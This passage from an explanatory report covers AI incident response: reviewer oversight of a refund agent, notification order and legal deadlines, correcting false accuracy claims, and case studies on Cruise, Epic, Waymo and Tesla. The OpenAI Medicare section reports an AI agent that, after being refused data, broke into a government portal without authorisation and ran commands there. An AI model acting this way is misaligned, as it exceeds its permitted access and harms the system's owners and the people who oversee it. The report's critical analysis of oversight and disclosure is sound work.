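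Planted errors might also make reviewers more attentive, since they would see errors more often. Weber and Taneja recommend such checks but didn't test this effect. The evidence for the other common remedies is no stronger.

Rotating reviewers seems sensible given the decline Anthropic measured, although Anthropic compared early and late prompts and didn't test rotation. At 90 seconds per decision, a reviewer reaches 50 decisions after 75 minutes, so the retailer could change reviewers every hour. But Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even when they were fresh.

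Requiring reviewers to give a reason for each approval would make it harder to approve without reading, especially if they have to name the rule that allows the refund. If this takes 15 seconds per approval, it adds nearly 17 hours of work a day, and the retailer needs 17 reviewers instead of 15. Reviewers may also start pasting the same reason every time. None of the experiments above tested whether giving reasons helps, so the retailer should try it with half its reviewers and compare how many planted errors each group catches.

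A limit on review speed, such as a button that stays inactive for 30 seconds, is a weak safeguard because people can wait without reading. Recording the speed is more useful. A reviewer who approves 800 decisions in a seven-hour day spends about 31 seconds on each, so the manager knows that the reviews aren't happening as planned.

A second reviewer could catch some of the errors the first one misses. If each independently catches half the errors, together they catch 75%. In practice, two people looking at the same draft on the same screen will tend to miss the same errors. Using an AI model as the second reviewer doesn't remove this problem. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a panel of nine AI judges whose shared errors left it with the equivalent of about two independent votes. Doubling every review would also take 30 people, so the retailer should do it only for the riskiest decisions.

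The retailer can also keep auditing 100 decisions a day, now drawn from those that reviewers have approved. The auditors should work from the customer's original request and the refund policy, without seeing the agent's draft or the reviewer's verdict. If the agent's true error rate is 3% and reviewers catch half the errors, about 1.5% of approved decisions are still wrong, so the audit will include about three wrong approvals every two days. The auditors will miss some of those, so the audit needs planted errors too.

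## Whom to notify, and by when

If a retailer's AI refund agent emails one customer's bank details to another, the retailer should first tell the customer whose details leaked. She can then ask her bank to watch the account or give her a new account number. These steps help more the sooner she takes them, so the retailer should call her within the hour, without waiting for its engineers to find the cause. It should also ask the customer who received the email to delete it.

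The same reasoning sets the rest of the order: the people who can prevent the most harm hear first.

1. People at risk. Here, that means the customer whose details leaked.
2. Affected organisations. The payment provider can watch for fraud, and the agent's maker can check whether the agent is leaking details at other shops.
3. Regulators. They can compare the incident with reports from other companies and restrict the system everywhere if they need to.
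4. Customers who rely on the system. The maker's other clients have to decide whether to keep their own agents running.
5. The public. Anyone who has read that the agent is "validated at 99% accuracy" may be relying on it.

The retailer can send the first three notices on the same morning, and may have to if a legal deadline is short. The order also changes if the retailer knows that somebody's details leaked but not whose, because a public notice is then the only way to reach that person.

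Reporting a failure to an authority doesn't correct what the public believes. SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, requires their developers to report certain incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The state exempts those reports from its public-records law and, from 2027, will publish only anonymised summaries. A developer could file a complete and accurate report and still leave a false safety claim on its website.

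### Duties and deadlines on December 4, 2026

The EU's main reporting duty for AI incidents, *Article 73* of the AI Act, doesn't yet apply in practice. It covers only providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control safety equipment. The duty was originally due to start on August 2, 2026. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since July 27, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the kind of system, so the reporting duty should have no practical effect before then.

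| Duty | Trigger | Deadline | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 20 | The provider has reason to think a high-risk system breaks the Act | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall it immediately, and inform those who use it | No: December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Not in practice: same dates |
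| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving one of the largest general-purpose models | Without undue delay | Yes |
| California, SB 53 | A critical safety incident involving a frontier model | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes |
| New York, RAISE Act | A safety incident involving a frontier model | 72 hours | No: January 1, 2027 |
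| US vehicle crash reporting | A crash involving an automated driving system | 5 days for serious crashes; monthly for most others | Yes |
| US vehicle defect reporting | The manufacturer determines that a vehicle has a safety defect | 5 working days | Yes |
| US medical device corrections and removals | The maker corrects or removes a device to reduce a risk to health | 10 working days from starting | Yes |

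Most of these laws require a report but don't require the company to return the system to human supervision. Article 20 comes closest, because it lists disabling a system as one corrective action, but a provider can also comply by fixing the system. A carmaker that reports a defect has to remedy it, which may take only a software update. Under the medical device rule, the duty to report begins only after the company has decided to act. A company that changes its X-ray software because the software misses tumours must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but this rule doesn't require it to put more radiologists in charge in the meantime.

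Under Article 73, a provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action, and the authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report. If both used all the time allowed after an ordinary serious incident, 22 days could pass before the authority acted, during which an agent as busy as the refund agent would make 88,000 decisions. An organisation therefore needs its own demotion rule even where the reporting law is strict.

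Article 73 also requires the provider to tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the failure's causes. Removing the agent's access to the payment system should be allowed before then, because it leaves the model unchanged, but retraining the model may not be. A provider that wants to install a fix on the first afternoon should tell the authority first and keep a copy of the old version.

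The company that uses a system may have to report too. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, a law firm's summary of draft guidance, explains that if the provider can't be reached, for instance if it doesn't answer within 24 hours, its obligations pass to the company using the system. The guidance (European Commission, 2025) covers high-risk systems but not the separate duty for general-purpose models. A refund agent is probably not high-risk, so the leak of bank details would more likely fall under privacy law. In the EU, a company normally has 72 hours to tell the data-protection authority about a leak that puts people at risk.

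The event that starts the clock can matter as much as the number of days. The 15 days under Article 73 can't run past the point at which the provider, or the company using the system, has known about the incident for that long. The five days for a vehicle defect run from the manufacturer's own determination that a defect exists, which gives the manufacturer a reason to determine it slowly. (The US regulator can penalise a company that should have decided sooner, but it has to prove this afterwards.)

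California has expanded its reporting rules for autonomous vehicles. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that the earlier rules required crash reports only for test vehicles. Companies with any type of permit must now send the state the same crash data that the federal government collects, and would have to continue even if the federal requirement ended. They must also report each time a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and needs a person to move it. The DMV had been learning of these stops from social media and the news. If a police officer issues a notice that a car broke a traffic law, the company must send it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer saw a clear danger of injury.

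### OpenAI and Medicare

None of these laws seems to have required OpenAI to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had broken into a government website. On June 18, 2026 (June 19 in Australia), an internal agent was researching medical spending as part of a test. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password, read parts of program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

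Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had recorded the break-in internally by August 12, during a review of billions of past agent runs. On September 10 it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the message about 35 hours later, confirmed the flaw on September 15, and took the portal offline that evening.

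The portal stayed online for 88 days after the break-in. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find out what its agent had done and at least 29 more to tell the agency, which then took five days to take the portal offline. The first delay is easier to excuse than the second, because finding one incident among billions of runs is hard. During the second, OpenAI already knew about a weakness in the agency's server that the agency was unaware of.

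ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that OpenAI attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Some checking is reasonable, because OpenAI's wider review covers about 50 petabytes of data and will turn up many false matches. Companies that pass on every one will waste their recipients' time and teach them to ignore the next warning. But once an organisation has good evidence that its agent entered a system without permission, it can send the notice before it knows how, why or how far. A 72-hour limit starting on August 12 would have required notice by August 15, and a 15-day limit by August 27. Article 73 lets a provider that is missing facts send an incomplete report first and a complete one later.

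SB 53 probably didn't cover the break-in, because its definition of a critical safety incident mainly covers death, injury or a risk of catastrophe. Even if it had applied, the report would have gone to California, not to Services Australia. *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, a Reuters story in The Standard, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that such notices were at their discretion.

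OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet California and EU requirements, made late notice more likely because it sets no deadline for warning affected outsiders. Under the framework, staff assess, investigate and contain an incident. As part of the response, they consider whether a law requires a report or whether other outreach is advisable. A company could follow every step and still leave the owner of a hacked server uninformed for a month. The retailer's plan should begin with a call to the affected customer, with the legal analysis done in parallel.

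The choice of address caused further delay. OpenAI reported its own agent's break-in to a public tips mailbox meant for outsiders who notice a flaw. Services Australia at first rated the incident "low" in impact, and the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard only on September 19. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later said that staff had seen the incident as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*. OpenAI had better contacts. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had met the deputy prime minister about a week before the email.

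The emails also show why an organisation can't leave public disclosure to the authority it has notified. On September 18, the agency's head of information security wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. His team was still checking logs to see what the agent had done, so a short delay was reasonable, but an open-ended one would have let the agency decide whether the public ever heard about the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed it later that month.

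On September 16, OpenAI announced that it would publish straightforward cases of AI misbehaviour within six business days and cases needing a minor investigation within 12. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*, complex cases can take longer, particularly those involving third parties. A break-in at a government agency is such a case, so the new targets would not have settled when to make it public. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* quotes the company as saying that no industry-wide framework exists for such disclosures.

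On October 6, Kwon apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney, saying "Our response here was not good enough" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). He said OpenAI had learnt that it is better to inform people even with partial information. The company now monitors models in training in real time, which he said had let it tell the state of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours. This is only one case, described by the company itself, but it suggests that lack of time was not the obstacle in August.

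Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon also agreed the Medicare break-in might never have become known without OpenAI's email. A company that had kept quiet might have avoided both the apology and the hearing. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times.

### Cruise and the missing twenty feet

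Cruise, General Motors' driverless-car company, met regulators within a day of its worst crash but didn't make sure they knew the most serious part of it. In August 2023, before that crash and days after California approved round-the-clock commercial service, Cruise's cars had blocked emergency crews, frozen at intersections and collided with a fire truck. At the time, the California DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily.

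On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise staff knew about the dragging by the next morning, when the company began meeting officials. The DMV said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise replied that it had played the whole video. The company's first written reports to NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, omitted the dragging. Cruise also kept telling reporters about the hit-and-run driver without mentioning the dragging.

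Cruise commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. In a January 2024 report, the firm concluded that staff had meant to show regulators the full video, but that bad internet connections had interrupted it in some meetings. Nobody described the dragging aloud, because they expected regulators to see it in the video. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and said the evidence did not establish that staff had set out to deceive them. Cruise paid for the inquiry, and the firm's conclusion fits poorly with the company's admission in November 2024, in an agreement with the US Justice Department, that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation.

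The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial service on October 24, 2023. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless operation across the country. It recalled the software in 950 cars in November, and its chief executive resigned. In December it cut about a quarter of its staff.

In 2024 Cruise returned to the road with human drivers, first in Phoenix and then in Dallas and Houston. It never regained its permit to operate without a human driver in California. GM announced in December 2024 that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion, though the California State Assembly's paper dates the decision to October. GM kept the technology for driver assistance in private cars.

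| Consequence | What caused it |
|---|---|
| Settlement with the pedestrian, reportedly $8 million to $12 million | The crash |
| Software recall of 950 cars | The crash |
| $1.5 million penalty from NHTSA | The incomplete account |
| $500,000 criminal fine | The incomplete account |
| $112,500 penalty from the California Public Utilities Commission | The incomplete account |
| Loss of the California permits | Both |
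| End of the robotaxi business | Both, along with GM's finances |

The three penalties for the incomplete account total about $2.1 million, less than the reported settlement. Losing the permits mattered far more, but nobody can say exactly how much of that loss came from the incomplete account. The DMV gave two main grounds for the suspension: the cars weren't safe for the public, and Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. After one of its cars dragged a person following a collision, Cruise might have lost its permits even if it had described the event fully. GM blamed growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

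Still, the incomplete account probably made the permits harder to recover. A regulator deciding whether to restore a permit relies heavily on what the company tells it, and Cruise had given officials reason to doubt its word. Pony.ai, another driverless-car company, is a loose comparison. California withdrew its driverless permit after one of its test cars hit a road divider and a sign in October 2021. According to the California State Assembly, the company fixed the faulty code at once, federal officials accepted the fix, and by late 2022 it had permission to drive again with a safety driver. But nobody was hurt in that crash, so the company's candour can't fully explain the outcome.

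The retailer can avoid Cruise's mistake by writing the worst known fact in the first sentence of every notice, such as "The agent sent your bank details to another customer." Showing this only on page six of an attached log would be unclear, even though the retailer could later say that it disclosed everything.

### Does disclosure create liability?

The retailer's lawyer may advise it to say as little as possible, because a customer who learns that her details leaked can sue, and her lawyer can quote the notice. Disclosure can also lead to an official investigation. HeadTopics reports that Australian police had not opened one in the Medicare case because nobody had formally reported a crime.

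Some of this fear is that if the retailer puts people back in charge of refunds on Tuesday, a jury might take the demotion as an admission that the agent should never have worked alone. Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence bars using a later safety measure to prove negligence, other wrongdoing, a defect in a product or its design, or the need for a warning. It applies to any measure that would have made the earlier harm less likely, so a demotion should qualify. The rule exists mainly to avoid discouraging repairs. A repair is also weak evidence of fault, since a careful company may improve its precautions after an accident it couldn't reasonably have prevented.

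The protection has several limits:

- It covers the measure, not what the company says about it. The customer's lawyer can't use the new approval step to prove negligence, but can generally use a letter that states "we should have tested this".
- It covers only measures taken after the harm in the lawsuit. If the retailer demotes the agent on Tuesday, restores it in January and leaks a second customer's details in February, the second customer can point to the demotion as proof that the retailer knew of the danger.
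- A court may admit the measure for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible, if the company disputes it. Suppose the retailer argues that no business could have people approve 4,000 refunds a day. The customer can then show that it had 15 reviewers doing so within the week.
- It governs what a court hears at trial. The customer's lawyers may still obtain the documents beforehand, and regulators can read them.
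- State courts have their own versions. California's Supreme Court has held that the state's rule doesn't apply to strict product liability, in which the customer need not prove carelessness.

Whether the rule covers internal investigations is not settled. Courts have often held that it doesn't cover a report on what went wrong, because the report is analysis and not a safety measure. Lawyers may be able to keep some investigations confidential on other grounds, but the company still can't withhold the underlying facts from a regulator entitled to them.

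The retailer's lawyer is right that a notice can help a customer win, but silence also carries legal risks, which grow with time. If the customer loses money that an early call would have saved, the retailer may have to pay for that too. The retailer may also miss a reporting deadline, or break laws against misleading claims if its public statements leave out the leak. It can reduce the risk in a notice by stating what it knows, saying what it doesn't know, and leaving out guesses about fault. Its lawyer should review the wording within a fixed time, such as 30 minutes, to avoid delaying the notice.

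Lawmakers can also make reporting safer. On November 10, Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare breach. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a planned regulator and significant penalties, including for companies that fail to give notice quickly. Companies that report in time are expected to get some protection from penalties. This matters most for incidents like this one, which an outsider might never have found. Australia has not yet put the protection into law. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review itself creates no reporting duty and sets no start date.

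## Finding which earlier claims no longer hold

After sending the urgent notices, the retailer still has to work out which of its older statements about the refund agent are wrong. "Validated at 99% accuracy" is the obvious candidate, and the claim register lists three places where it appears. The register may not include claims the retailer's chief executive made at a trade conference or promises the maker's sales team put on a slide.

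The search should cover everything that helped persuade someone to let the agent work alone: research papers, the model's documentation, sales material, regulatory filings and executives' remarks. For each claim, somebody records the exact words, the date and the place, then traces the claim to its evidence. This can take several steps and may not lead to a test. A slide may cite a press release that cites a paper, and the paper may describe a test of last year's model.

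The retailer then compares the failure with the evidence in three ways:

- Result. Did the testers count correctly, and would they get the same figure if they ran the test again on the same version?
- Scope. Did the test include the kind of case that failed?
- Method. Could the test have detected this failure at all? A test that marks refund decisions right or wrong won't notice that the email confirming a refund contains another customer's bank details.

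Each claim then falls into one of five groups:

| Outcome | Example from the refund agent | Response |
|---|---|---|
| False when made | The testers miscounted, and the agent got 30 of the 1,000 cases wrong, not 10 | Correction |
| True then but no longer | The agent was 99% accurate until the refund policy changed | Update |
| True but narrower than readers took it to be | The 1,000 cases included no gift-card refunds | Clarification |
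| Not supported by the evidence cited | "Never reveals customer data", after 300 tests | Correction that withdraws the claim |
| Still sound | "Answers most requests within a minute" | Nothing |

Dates usually show whether a claim needs a correction or an update. If the claim was already wrong on the day the company published it, it needs a correction, even if the company found out much later. Companies will be tempted to call this an update, because an update implies that nobody made a mistake. A claim that fits two rows should get the stronger response.

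The 99% figure is still correct for the 1,000 past cases, of which the agent decided 990 correctly. But since the refund policy changed, the agent's error rate has been about 3%. If five days of audits find 15 errors in 500 decisions, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 2% to 5%. This excludes the 1% error rate that the figure implies, so "99% accurate" is false for the agent's current work.

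The same words may therefore need different treatment in different places. The maker's dated test report is still sound. The returns page needs updating because customers read it as a description of the current service. The maker's advertising reaches shops with other refund policies, so it needs a note that the test used only one policy.

### Three hundred tests without a failure

Suppose the maker also advertises that the agent "never reveals customer data", because none of the agent's emails leaked any in 300 test requests. If the true leak rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean tests would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A rate above 1% is therefore unlikely, but a rate of 0.5% would produce 300 clean tests 22% of the time, so the maker can't rule it out. At 95% confidence, the maker can claim only that the agent leaks data in fewer than about 1% of requests, which still allows up to 40 leaks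 a day if the agent handles 4,000 requests a day.

A quick way to do this calculation, when no test has failed, is to divide 3 by the number of tests. It takes about 3,000 tests without a failure to support a claim that the failure rate is below 0.1%, and about 300,000 to support a claim that it is below one in 100,000. The test cases also have to resemble real requests and be independent of one another. Three hundred rewordings of the same request are much weaker evidence than 300 different requests.

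At one leak in 100,000 decisions, the rate in the earlier examples, 300 tests would find no leaks 99.7% of the time. Since the agent was almost certain to pass, passing was hardly evidence that it never leaks. The maker can withdraw that claim without waiting to learn whether the fault existed during the test or arrived with a later version, because the test couldn't have supported the claim in either case.

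### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American maker of medical-records software, released a model that warns hospital staff which patients are likely to develop it. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, which scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Because the model only alerts staff and doesn't treat patients, its history is an example of correcting a claim rather than returning a system to human supervision.

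The Becker's Hospital Review article *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* traces the original claim to the model's fact sheet, which gave an area under the curve (AUC) of 76% to 83%. AUC measures how often the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect model gives 100%.

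In June 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis prediction model on their own hospital's records. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays, and found an AUC of 0.63. The stays dated from December 2018 to October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all patients, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. In 1,000 typical stays, about 70 patients had sepsis. The model flagged about 180 patients, including only about 23 of the 70 with sepsis, and missed the other 47.

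Epic disputed the study, saying that the researchers had used a hypothetical approach and skipped the tuning a hospital needs to do before deploying the model, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Tuning could have reduced the number of missed cases, for example by lowering the score that triggers an alert, at the expense of more false alarms. But the Michigan hospital's threshold was within the range Epic suggested, and changing it wouldn't have raised the AUC, which takes every possible threshold into account.

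Most of the gap seems to have come from how each side measured performance. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, whereas the Michigan team used clinical criteria and ignored scores that came after a doctor had stepped in. A member of the team said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis" and that the two sides differed over when sepsis begins. He said the billing definition was imprecise and was not the one that matters to patients.

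The sepsis model's inputs included antibiotic orders, which made the problem worse. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so the model could score well by relying on those orders. Researchers at Michigan later tested this and found that the model couldn't tell high-risk patients from low-risk ones before they received treatment (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, 2024).

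Other hospitals got very different results. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 across outside studies. At least one hospital reached the top of Epic's range, so the fact sheet wasn't simply false.

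The claim fits best among those the cited evidence didn't support. Hospitals buy sepsis alarms to find cases their doctors haven't noticed, but Epic's figure didn't measure how well its alarm did that. The claim needed correcting even if Epic had done every calculation properly.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, addresses earlier criticisms of how Epic built the model, and lets each hospital adjust it using data from its own past patients. The first large outside test was *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. Both versions scored the same patients, with the old one running silently in the background.

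| Who measured, and where | Version | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Epic, on its fact sheet | 1 | 0.76 to 0.83 |
| Outside researchers, Michigan, 2018–2019 | 1 | 0.63 |
| Epic, three sites | 2 | 0.83 to 0.86 |
| Outside researchers, four health systems, 2023–2025 | 1 | 0.65 to 0.84 |
| The same researchers and patients | 2 | 0.82 to 0.92 |

This time the outside results broadly match the developer's, and two of the researchers had also worked on the critical 2021 study, which makes the finding a little more convincing. Outside readers can't check Epic's own figures for version 2, because the paper's citation for them is a video call with two Epic employees.

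The new result is also easy to overgeneralize. The researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within the first hour, before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against relying on the scores then. At Michigan, this removed 30% of the sepsis cases. All four health systems had also adjusted the model to their own patients, so the study doesn't show how well it works at hospitals that use it as delivered. With the alert level set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients the model flagged had sepsis.

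A model's AUC also depends on what researchers count. At Michigan, it was 0.82 when the researchers judged each hospital stay once, by whether the model raised a correct warning at any point. It fell to 0.75 when they judged every score by whether sepsis followed within four hours. Both figures are correct, so if a hospital compares one product's 0.82 with another's 0.75, the difference may come entirely from the methods used to measure them.

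Releasing a better model also doesn't correct what a company said about the old one. In August 2025, by Epic's count, 95 healthcare organisations used version 2 and more than 100 still used the original. Staff at the organisations using the original needed to know that the fact sheet's range might not apply there.

### Waymo's crash figures

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on a public safety page, using data through June 2026 from 271.3 million miles driven with nobody at the wheel in five urban areas. The company reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. That is about 3 serious crashes, compared with 58 expected at the human rate, and about 180 injury crashes, compared with about 1,020.

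The comparison covers only surface streets. Waymo left freeways out of the human figures and says on the page that it has too few freeway miles for a separate comparison. The failures that led California to bar Waymo's cars from freeways in November 2026 therefore don't invalidate these percentages, but the percentages also aren't evidence that the cars can handle a freeway work zone.

A crash count would be a poor measure of the problem even if it covered freeways. Potter notes that Waymo described more than a dozen drives into closed freeway work zones in a June federal filing. If a dozen of those drives had each injured someone, and Waymo had added them to its total, the 82% reduction would have become 81%. The total also combines crashes from every software version since the service began, so a fault introduced by a new version barely changes it.

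Independent work supports the overall claim. The 76% reduction that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found in Phoenix is close to Waymo's own figures for the city, 71% for crashes with injuries and 77% for crashes that set off an airbag. The institute's and Waymo's figures don't measure exactly the same thing, and both rely on crash reports that Waymo files with the federal government, so an error in the reports could affect both. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* cites the newspaper's analysis of federal data, which found that Waymo's crash rate per mile was falling. Waymo's accidents in Los Angeles tripled last year, but it also put more cars on the road.

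Crash reports would not have revealed that cars were entering closed lanes in work zones. When Waymo recalled its software, federal data listed four incidents on or near Phoenix-area freeways, and none involved a construction zone, according to the Arizona Daily Star. A useful measure would be the number of times cars entered closed lanes per work zone passed.

Waymo's safety page can stay as it is, but its announcement of the same results needs to specify "on surface streets." In the announcement, posted on September 24, Waymo called the data "unequivocal" and said that at least 841 people had avoided injuries. It linked to the full method but did not mention surface streets or freeways. Waymo had resumed carrying passengers on freeways two months earlier, so a freeway passenger could reasonably have thought that the figures covered her trip.

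The November failures cast more doubt on other claims. Waymo says on its safety page that it relies on its safety case, not the crash comparison, to establish whether its cars are safe enough to deploy. Whatever the safety case argued about freeway work zones should therefore be re-examined, as should the company's statement in July that it was returning to freeways after software updates "to improve our performance around highway construction zones". The updates may well have improved performance, but a passenger would have taken the statement to mean that the problem was under control.

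### How the law judges an impression

A company can't always defend a statement by showing that it was literally true. The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer-protection agency, asks whether a claim is likely to mislead people acting reasonably, on a point that matters to their decisions. It considers the overall impression an advertisement leaves, including what it omits.

California's case against Tesla was mainly about the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", which Tesla used from May 2021 to advertise driver-assistance features. Tesla also wrote that the system was designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The California DMV objected that the cars couldn't drive themselves when Tesla published these claims, and in late 2025 it said they still couldn't.

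At a hearing in June 2024, Tesla's lawyers argued that the company had given drivers numerous disclosures about the need to supervise the car, and that "capability" in "Full Self-Driving Capability" referred to what the cars would do after future software updates (Claims Journal, *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV*, 2024). A judge let the case go ahead. After a full hearing in July 2025, the judge issued a proposed decision that both "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading names, and the California DMV adopted that finding in December (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025).

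Attack of the Fanboy reports that the judge held the department may act to prevent deceptive advertising without evidence that anyone was deceived or hurt. In the refund agent's case, the retailer likewise can't leave a misleading sentence on its returns page just because no customer has complained about it.

The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. The department permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before the sales suspension began. Tesla stopped using the name in its California marketing and kept both licences, according to California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). It had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", and the department accepted that clarification. A clarification works best inside the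 claim itself, so that people read both together.

Tesla sued in February 2026 to overturn the finding, days after changing its marketing, and argues among other things that the department lacked proof about consumers, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling*. The court doesn't appear to have ruled yet.

Private customers face a harder task than the department did. Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reports that a federal appeals court broke up a class action over Tesla's self-driving claims because nothing proved that all the buyers had seen the same statement on Tesla's website. The court didn't need to find the statement true to rule this way, so a company that wins on this ground may still need to correct what it said.

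Texas has used consumer-protection law to challenge a company's claim about its AI's accuracy. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises hospital patients' conditions for medical staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000 (a hallucination is something the AI made up). The state's attorney general alleged that such figures were probably inaccurate and may have misled hospitals. In a settlement announced in September 2024, the company agreed that when it advertises accuracy measures, it will explain what they mean and how it calculates them. It paid no fine and denied wrongdoing.

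The number alone was reason to question the claim, whatever evidence the company had. To support a rate below one severe hallucination per 100,000 summaries, someone would have to check about 300,000 summaries carefully enough to notice a severe hallucination, and find none. A hospital could have asked how many summaries the company had checked, who checked them, and what counted as "severe".

SB 53 adds a narrower rule that bars the AI developers it covers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. The law defines catastrophic risk roughly as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. The attorney general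 can seek up to $1 million per violation from these larger developers. The 99% claim about the refund agent is well outside this rule, though ordinary advertising law still covers it.

SB 53 exempts a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose a developer wrote in March, after careful tests, that its model couldn't break out of a test environment and attack critical infrastructure, and then learned in July that it could. The March statement was false, but probably not a violation. If the developer repeated it in August, it would struggle to claim good faith. The law doesn't specify whether leaving the March statement online counts as repeating it, so a careful developer would correct the statement as soon as it learned it was false.

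## Writing and publishing the correction

A correction notice is a public statement that identifies the earlier claim, explains what was wrong with it, and gives its replacement. Deleting "validated at 99% accuracy" would fix the retailer's returns page, but it wouldn't tell people who had already read the claim that it was wrong. A customer whose refund the agent wrongly refused last week would still think the refusal was almost certainly right, and the payment provider would still have the old figure on file.

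### What a notice should contain

A notice about an AI system needs eight items:

1. The original claim, quoted exactly, with its date and where it appeared.
2. What was wrong with it.
3. How the error came to light, and who found it.
4. Who may have relied on the claim, and what they should do now.
5. The figure that replaces the old one, with its uncertainty.
6. What the system may now do without a person's approval.
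7. What the organisation still doesn't know.
8. The date of the next update.

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) advises journal editors. Under its 2019 guidelines, a retraction notice should identify the article, name whoever is retracting it, give the reasons and use objective language. COPE revised the guidelines in September 2025. According to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, a notice can also credit the outsider who raised the concern, if that person agrees, and should mention any relevant outside investigation.

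COPE's *Retraction guidelines* (2025) says that retractions are meant to correct the literature, not to punish the authors, because honest mistakes can also make a paper unreliable. The retailer's notice doesn't need to blame anyone either, but it does need to make clear what readers should stop believing.

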